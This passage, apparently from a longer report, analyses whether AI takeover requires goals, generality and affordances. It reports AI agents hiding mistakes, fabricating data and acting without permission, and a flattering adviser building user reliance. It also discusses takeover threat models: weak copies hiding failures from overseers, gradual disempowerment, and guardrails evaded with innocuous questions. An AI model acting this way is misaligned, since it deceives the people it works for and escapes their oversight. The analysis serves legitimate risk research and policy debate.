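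Readers of the post also objected that a small agent on a laptop would achieve little without money, however good its strategy, and that people facing the first strategic agents would have other AI tools to help them. The author replied that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable groups of people, and that AI systems could use most of the same tools. This answers the objections but makes the argument partly circular, because an agent that has such resources, and uses them better than any group of people could, is already close to taking over.

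*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, also argues that AGI is a poor description of the most dangerous systems. It proposes the concept of power-intelligence, an agent's capacity to exert influence across a range of similar environments that contain other agents. On this account, an AI system is dangerous if it has high power-intelligence and its relations with other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. These relations include competition and dependence. For example, an AI system that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive. It would lose this reason once robots could do the job, even if its own abilities stayed the same.

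Neither argument shows that an agent could take over with no generality. An agent that hires chemists has to tell a good chemist from a fraud, and influencing many kinds of people is itself a broad ability. The arguments therefore narrow the claim, since a system well short of AGI might take over if it had the skills for gaining power and some way of getting everything else done.

Proponents could reply that the agent and its helpers are general as a group. This would keep the claim true but make it much less useful, because any system that can pay or persuade people could then acquire generality. A developer who says a system is safe because it is narrow would have to show that it lacks strategic skills and cannot get people or other systems to supply them.

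### Many weak copies

Many weak systems might achieve what one could not if they copied themselves and kept trying. The assistant described earlier, with 90 percent reliability at each step, would usually fail a 20-step task, but its copies could repeat the attempt until one succeeded. Suppose they try one after another, and each failure has a 5 percent chance of alerting people who can stop them all. The chance that a copy succeeds before this happens is 73 percent for a 20-step task, but only about 0.05 percent for a 100-step task. In a task as long as a takeover, the copies would need to hide their failures or correct one another's mistakes. They would also need computers to run on and money to pay for them, and extra copies would not help with a step that none of them could do. If they overcame these problems, the group would be highly capable even though its members were not, so the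 claim's capability requirement would apply to the group rather than to each member. Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people could lose power permanently to many comparable systems as well as to one, but that the defenders in such a world would probably have better AI tools too.

### Power-seeking without a single goal

A system might seek power without having an overall goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider an AI system whose behaviour comes from many competing habits, each of which applies only in certain situations. They argue that training selects habits for their usefulness, and that some useful habits could be dangerous. For example, an agent trained on business tasks might learn to ask for more access than it needs because this often helped, without making a long-term plan. They also expect that very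 general systems could plan and would then recognise the value of power.

The claim therefore holds only if goal-directedness is defined broadly enough to include habits that training selected for their results. Under that definition, an inspector cannot establish that a system lacks goal-directedness just by showing that it has no single, stable goal.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a more serious challenge to the claim in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper. They argue that many small advances in AI could lead to "gradual disempowerment", in which people permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover.

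Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need officials, soldiers and voters. If AI systems do most of the work and thinking, institutions can neglect people's interests and lose less by it. The problem can also spread from one part of society to another. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers can still use its wealth to influence the government.

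*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. At first, a financial firm makes money by replacing its traders with AI, and politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, so their competitors do the same. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had a better strategy. Officials no longer understand the software behind public services well enough to change it. By the time anyone notices that the systems are pursuing measures of success that differ from what is good for people, it may be too late to replace them.

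Competition can cause a loss of control even if nobody intends it. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other leaves its decisions to AI and grows by 8 percent. After 20 years the second company accounts for 72 percent of their combined size, and after 50 years for 91 percent. People still control the first company's decisions, but those decisions matter less and less.

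This competition could begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people's first competitors will probably be teams of people and AI assistants. If such a team works faster but its output no longer reflects its human members' values, its success means that those values guide less of the important work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who saw their influence shrinking would argue about the reasons, organise and resist, as they have with earlier technologies. Even the expectation of powerful AI can change what happens, as a published forecast can. This resistance would make a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely, but Jedlička warns that it could itself lead to serious conflict.

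In the example of the two companies, a tax that removed the second company's growth advantage would stop its share from rising. According to 80,000 Hours, Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue and rules that require human oversight. The dispute is about whether people would adopt such measures while they still had the influence to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful standard for such arguments, which must explain how AI gains influence, why the safeguards fail and how the damage becomes permanent. The case for gradual disempowerment is strong on how AI could gain influence, but much weaker on why people could never get it back.

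Even if people could not keep control, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe would not refute the claim that takeover requires all three properties, because the AI systems in it could have all three. They do not seek power for themselves, but they do follow people's directions, often ruthlessly. A trading system that tries to make money, for example, has a goal.

A version with goal-free systems tests the claim better. Suppose every bank uses a predictor with no goals and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 90 percent, while every ministry plans its spending from the same predictor's forecasts. The banks want profits and the politicians want votes, so they keep using the most accurate forecasts they can get. After 30 years, nobody remembers how to judge a loan or a budget without the predictor. People would have lost control of much of their economy even though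 the predictor never preferred any outcome.

Proponents reply that the claim is about takeover, not every loss of control. This is a good reply as long as bankers and ministers can still reject the forecasts, because they hold the power even if they rarely use it. It is less convincing if software acts on the forecasts automatically and nobody can switch it off without ruining the economy. AI systems would then have power over people that people could not take back, which is what takeover means here.

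Proponents could say that the whole arrangement is goal-directed. This would be true if the software chose loans to maximise profit, but software that follows a fixed rule of lending above 90 percent need not have a goal. The case therefore refutes the claim if takeover includes power that AI systems acquire because people depend on them. It does not refute the narrower claim that an AI system will not itself bring about a takeover unless it has goals. Whichever definition of takeover is used, the case shows that people can lose control of a system without goals.

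Changing the design of one system would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In the scenario it examines, AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford what they need to survive. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

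### Advice that people stop checking

A system that can only give advice seems to leave people in control, because they can ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how this freedom can shrink over a long relationship. Let ε be the share of a person's actions that follow the advice. After each message it becomes:

(1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

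Here η measures how much the message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. The adviser is rewarded for the person's approval. People who rely on an adviser question it less and approve of it more, so a flattering message can reduce approval now but increase it later.

In Oberman's numerical example, an adviser can send messages designed to build a person's reliance on it. Each message closes 1 percent of the remaining gap to complete reliance, and reliance does not fade. The message earns 0.1 less approval than the most helpful answer, but it raises approval in every later round by the increase in reliance. The adviser values each round 5 percent less than the one before. If reliance returns to zero after every session, building it never increases the adviser's discounted total approval in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. Without these resets, an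 adviser that maximised this total would send 64 such messages in a row, and the person would then follow its advice 47 percent of the time.

Testing the adviser before release would miss this problem, because its messages change how much influence it has after release. A fixed limit on its influence would reduce the loss of control, and short enough sessions would remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo the effects of advice the person had already followed.

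An adviser trained for approval has a goal, so the model does not show that goal-free systems are dangerous. It challenges Scientist AI's other restriction, the limit on affordances, because it shows that a system that can only talk may gain more and more ability to affect the world. Such a system still has affordances, so the model narrows Bengio and colleagues' version of the claim without refuting it.

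Scientist AI's training is meant to exclude rewards for approval, which would remove its incentive to make people rely on it. But Oberman notes that people's abilities also decline when they stop using them, whatever the adviser's incentives. A driver who follows directions for a year may no longer be able to find the way alone. Bank staff who rely on the predictor could likewise lose the ability to judge loans.

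### People who supply the goals

A person can also supply the goals that a system lacks. Suppose a colonel is planning a coup and needs 12 officers to join. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting the plot, it has about a 7 percent chance of staying secret. The colonel then uses a predictor, which has no goals and only estimates probabilities, to assess every officer in the army, and picks 12 who each have a 2 percent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that it stays secret rises to about 78 percent.

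If the coup succeeds, the colonel may gain power that nobody can take back, but no AI system will have taken over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly distinguish a takeover catastrophe, in which AGI disempowers people, from a misuse catastrophe, in which people use AGI to dominate others. They argue that misuse on this scale requires an AI system that reliably does what its operators want. Aligning AI systems with their operators' goals can therefore reduce the risk of takeover while increasing the risk of misuse.

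The argument assumes that AGI has goals, but the same problem could arise with a predictor that has none. It has no aims that could conflict with the colonel's, and its forecasts are just as accurate for a plotter as for the government. Removing an AI system's goals takes away one reason for it to turn against people, but doesn't give it a reason to refuse to help a plotter.

Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, write propaganda for particular groups of voters or plan how to suppress an opposition. They propose using another copy of the system as a guardrail to check its questions and answers. This could stop an ordinary customer, but the colonel might get past it by asking harmless-looking questions about each officer's career. It would also offer little protection against people who controlled the system and could switch the guardrail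 off. Bengio and colleagues say that dealing with misuse requires laws, regulation and international treaties as well as technical measures.

People could also influence the predictor through its training data. The 2026 safety results from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues don't cover cases where someone engineers the data or the prior so that accurate training leads to harmful outcomes. For example, if a government removed every record of cracks in its dams, the predictor might estimate that the dams were safe, even though its training method was sound and it had no goal.

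The claim about AI takeover doesn't cover misuse in which people choose the plans and carry them out. If the colonel instead gives the goal to a scaffold that chooses and carries out plans by itself, the scaffold and predictor together form an agent. The claim does cover that agent, but it gives no reason to think the agent is safe, because the agent could have all three properties and take over.

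Bengio and colleagues' more cautious wording covers only "most categories" of loss-of-control risk, so it is compatible with all these cases. A developer who relies on it should have to list the remaining risks. For a general predictor without goals, that list should include misuse and gradual disempowerment.

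## Whether the missing property stays missing

A system can lack a property when its developers finish it and gain that property soon after release. A short program can turn a predictor into an agent, so the protection from the missing property lasts only if nobody with access wants to write that program, or if something stops those who do. Researchers have debated how strong the pressure to build agents is since 2012, mostly when discussing tool AI, meaning AI that people use and direct.

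### The case for tool AI and the reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that very capable AI would be an agent. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ask for another or ignore it.

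In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then describes that action, its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent takes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought practically all existing software could run this way, and he expected the same of very capable AI.

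He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would be unlikely to use a theory of safe agents, so the right response was security measures to stop them. This reasonably answers the Singularity Institute, which was working on such a theory, but it implies that tool AI stays safe only if someone enforces the restriction.

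Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its stability control without input from the driver, and a factory robot makes its own movements rather than suggesting them to a worker. Asking a person is usually more trouble than the advice is worth. Yudkowsky also doubted that describing a plan was simple. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have to trust the claim because they can't check it. Programmers could make the system choose explanations that lead users to good decisions, but it would then be selecting its words for their effect on people, which the separation was supposed to prevent.

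A tool's own advice could also lead people to turn it into an agent. The online post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan makes full use of the available resources, including the AI system itself. If the shipping company asked a planning tool how to cut its costs, the tool might correctly answer that the cheapest method was to connect the tool to the purchasing system and let it place the orders.

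### Why agents might win

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents will replace tools because they act faster and learn better.

The argument about speed is that a company gains more by removing people as its programs improve, because a process can go no faster than its slowest step allows. Say a program takes one minute to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total only from 11 minutes to 10.1, while removing the person cuts it to one. Removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast with the original program and 101 times as fast with the faster one.

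People may also stop improving the decisions. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Players came to contribute mainly by preparing openings.

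Branwen argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data and computations. For example, a laboratory might want to find, to the nearest milligram, the lowest dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams at which a compound kills cells. It needs about 1,000 tests if it fixes all the doses in advance, but only about ten if it uses each result to choose a next dose that halves the remaining range, because 2^10 = 1,024. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Branwen credits self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman level.

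Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, and it then performs as well as a tool. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, so a tool could still be the better choice once the risk of harm is taken into account.

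Branwen's argument about learning defines action very broadly, to include a network's choice of which words in a sentence to focus on and how long to compute before answering. A pure predictor can make both choices without preferring any state of the world. The laboratory could likewise find its dose with a fixed rule for halving the range. Branwen therefore makes a strong case for letting systems choose data and computations, but a much weaker one for giving them goals in the outside world. The difference between the two narrows when a system collects its own data from people or machines, because it then needs access to them and a reason to prefer some results to others.

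### Drexler's contrary view

Drexler argues that general, self-directed agents offer no compelling advantage, because services could do everything people want from such agents. He expects scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to encourage people to develop them, but thinks military and economic competition do not require them.

He also thinks people can supervise AI research without slowing it down. They would set the objectives and watch for signs of danger, but stay outside the fast loop in which programs design and test other programs. Leaders can similarly keep control of strategy by approving in advance a plan that includes immediate responses to particular events, as US nuclear strategy does.

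Drexler and Branwen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Drexler is the leading critic of the idea that AI must consist of agents, but he counts agents with bounded tasks among his services and accepts that software will take over decisions where speed matters most. He rejects the need for a single general agent that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world at large. He still expects people to build such an agent unless someone actively prevents it, partly because advanced services would make building it easier. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, another online post, quotes a later statement in which he describes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

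### Agents in 2026

Events have supported Branwen's view on demand. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

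The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

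Ordinary work also seems harder for agents than these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of how long a task agents can complete 80 percent of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those from Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

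Agents remain weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training with rewards has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately, but it is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

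Agents have also contributed to scientific results, most clearly in mathematics. Teams of agents wrote the computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and, with closer human direction, the classification of finite simple groups. People had already proved both theorems, and the agents produced versions that software could verify. These projects show that agents can sustain a large technical effort, but are weaker evidence that agents can make discoveries.

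Companies have kept developing agents even though the agents misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of agents misbehaving under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The cases arose during training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

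In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). None of these cases was a takeover, but they suggest that a developer who promises to keep a predictor free of goals should have to explain how it would notice if that changed, and how quickly.

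*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to turn their systems into agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their engineers intend. The events of 2026 fit the first claim well, but the second is much harder to establish from them because companies were deliberately training their systems to act as agents.

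The popularity of agents also doesn't show that difficult work requires them. A customer may choose an agent because it needs less supervision, even if a skilled person using a predictor could have produced an equally good result. The history of language models counts somewhat against Branwen's argument about learning, since much of their general ability came from predicting text that they had no part in choosing. Training with rewards then made them better at many tasks, but it usually makes a system both more skilled and more goal-directed, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

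A fairer test would give the same difficult projects to two teams with equally capable models. One team would use agents, while the other would use a predictor and have people make every plan. The researchers would compare the quality of the results, the time taken and the hours of human work. If the second team produced equally good results but took longer, goal-free systems could do the same work more slowly. If it failed no matter how much time it had, Barnett and Gillen's view that the hardest research requires goal-directed AI would be much more convincing.

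### Liability, licences and agreements

If agents are more profitable, developers need a reason to leave the missing property out. Aguirre would give them one through strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. The law already applies strict liability to explosives and some other very hazardous materials. Aguirre would extend it to AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases.

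Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by qualifying for a safe harbour. The safe harbour would cover systems that are weak, narrow or passive, those trained and run with computing power well below Aguirre's proposed caps, and those with a sufficient guarantee of safety. In most cases, the developer would have to submit a safety case to an agency or an approved auditor.

The liability rule could change whether a company chooses an agent or a tool. In an invented example, an agent would earn $50 million a year more than a tool but would have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If victims can prove fault only one time in ten, the company expects to pay $10 million a year, and the agent is worth $40 million a year more than the tool. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay the full $100 million,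 and the agent is worth $50 million a year less.

But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one could pay at most $2 billion, its expected payment under strict liability would be only $20 million, and the agent would again be more profitable. Liability is weakest against takeover, because there might be no court left to award damages. Aguirre would allow judges to halt dangerous projects before they cause harm, and he accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks to the public. He therefore wants governments to introduce licences as well, with requirements that rise through the tiers described earlier.

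The definition of "passive" is the most important detail for a system that might regain a property. Like Aguirre's test for autonomy, it depends partly on what a system could do after modest modification, so a general predictor that needs only a scaffold to become an agent would probably not qualify. He also says that regulators should assume people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. These standards are demanding, and Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One option he mentions is a question-answering system that avoids questions about what to do.

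A developer could escape national rules by moving abroad, so Aguirre also proposes an international agreement, beginning with the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the training and running of AI systems. Countries that stayed out would face restrictions on buying the best chips. The chips could require regular permission to keep working, so the agency could stop a model by withholding that permission.

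Using chips to count operations would be a good way to enforce the caps on computing power but a poor way to keep AI systems from becoming goal-directed, because the scaffold that turns a model into an agent adds hardly any operations. The same million answers could go to a million separate customers or to one agent working towards a single goal. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see how the answers were used, which requires much more intrusive access than a count of operations.

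Parts of this scheme are law as of late 2026. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and has special rules for general-purpose models, but Aguirre criticises it for not prohibiting the development of AGI or superintelligence. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power that month to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

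In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. Neither the European act nor the American order offers developers Aguirre's bargain of lighter liability for leaving out one of the three properties. A developer who leaves one out still bears most of the commercial cost.

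### Relying on two restrictions

Scientist AI restricts both goals and affordances, so that one restriction can still provide protection if the other fails. How much this helps depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. The following figures are invented. If each restriction fails in 10 percent of deployments, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But a user's scaffold could defeat both at once, by giving the system a goal and carrying out its answers. Let this happen in 8 percent of deployments. If each restriction still fails 10 percent of the time overall, it must also fail for separate reasons in about 2.2 percent of the other deployments. The chance that both fail is then:

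0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08

The two restrictions now fail together about eight times as often as the first calculation suggested, although each is as reliable as before. Testers who checked them one at a time would find the same 10 percent failure rate with or without the shared cause. To detect it, they would have to count how often both fail together in trials where some users try to build agents. In 1,000 such trials, they would expect about 10 double failures if the restrictions were independent and about 80 with the shared cause.

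The developer would also gain little by improving each restriction separately. Halving the separate failures leaves the total at about 8 percent, while halving the number of successful scaffolds reduces it to about 4 percent. To block more scaffolds, the developer could keep the model on its own computers, limit how many linked questions a customer can ask, and look for software that keeps feeding answers back into new questions. These measures would not work against someone who stole a copy of the model, or against the developer itself if it decided an agent would be more profitable.
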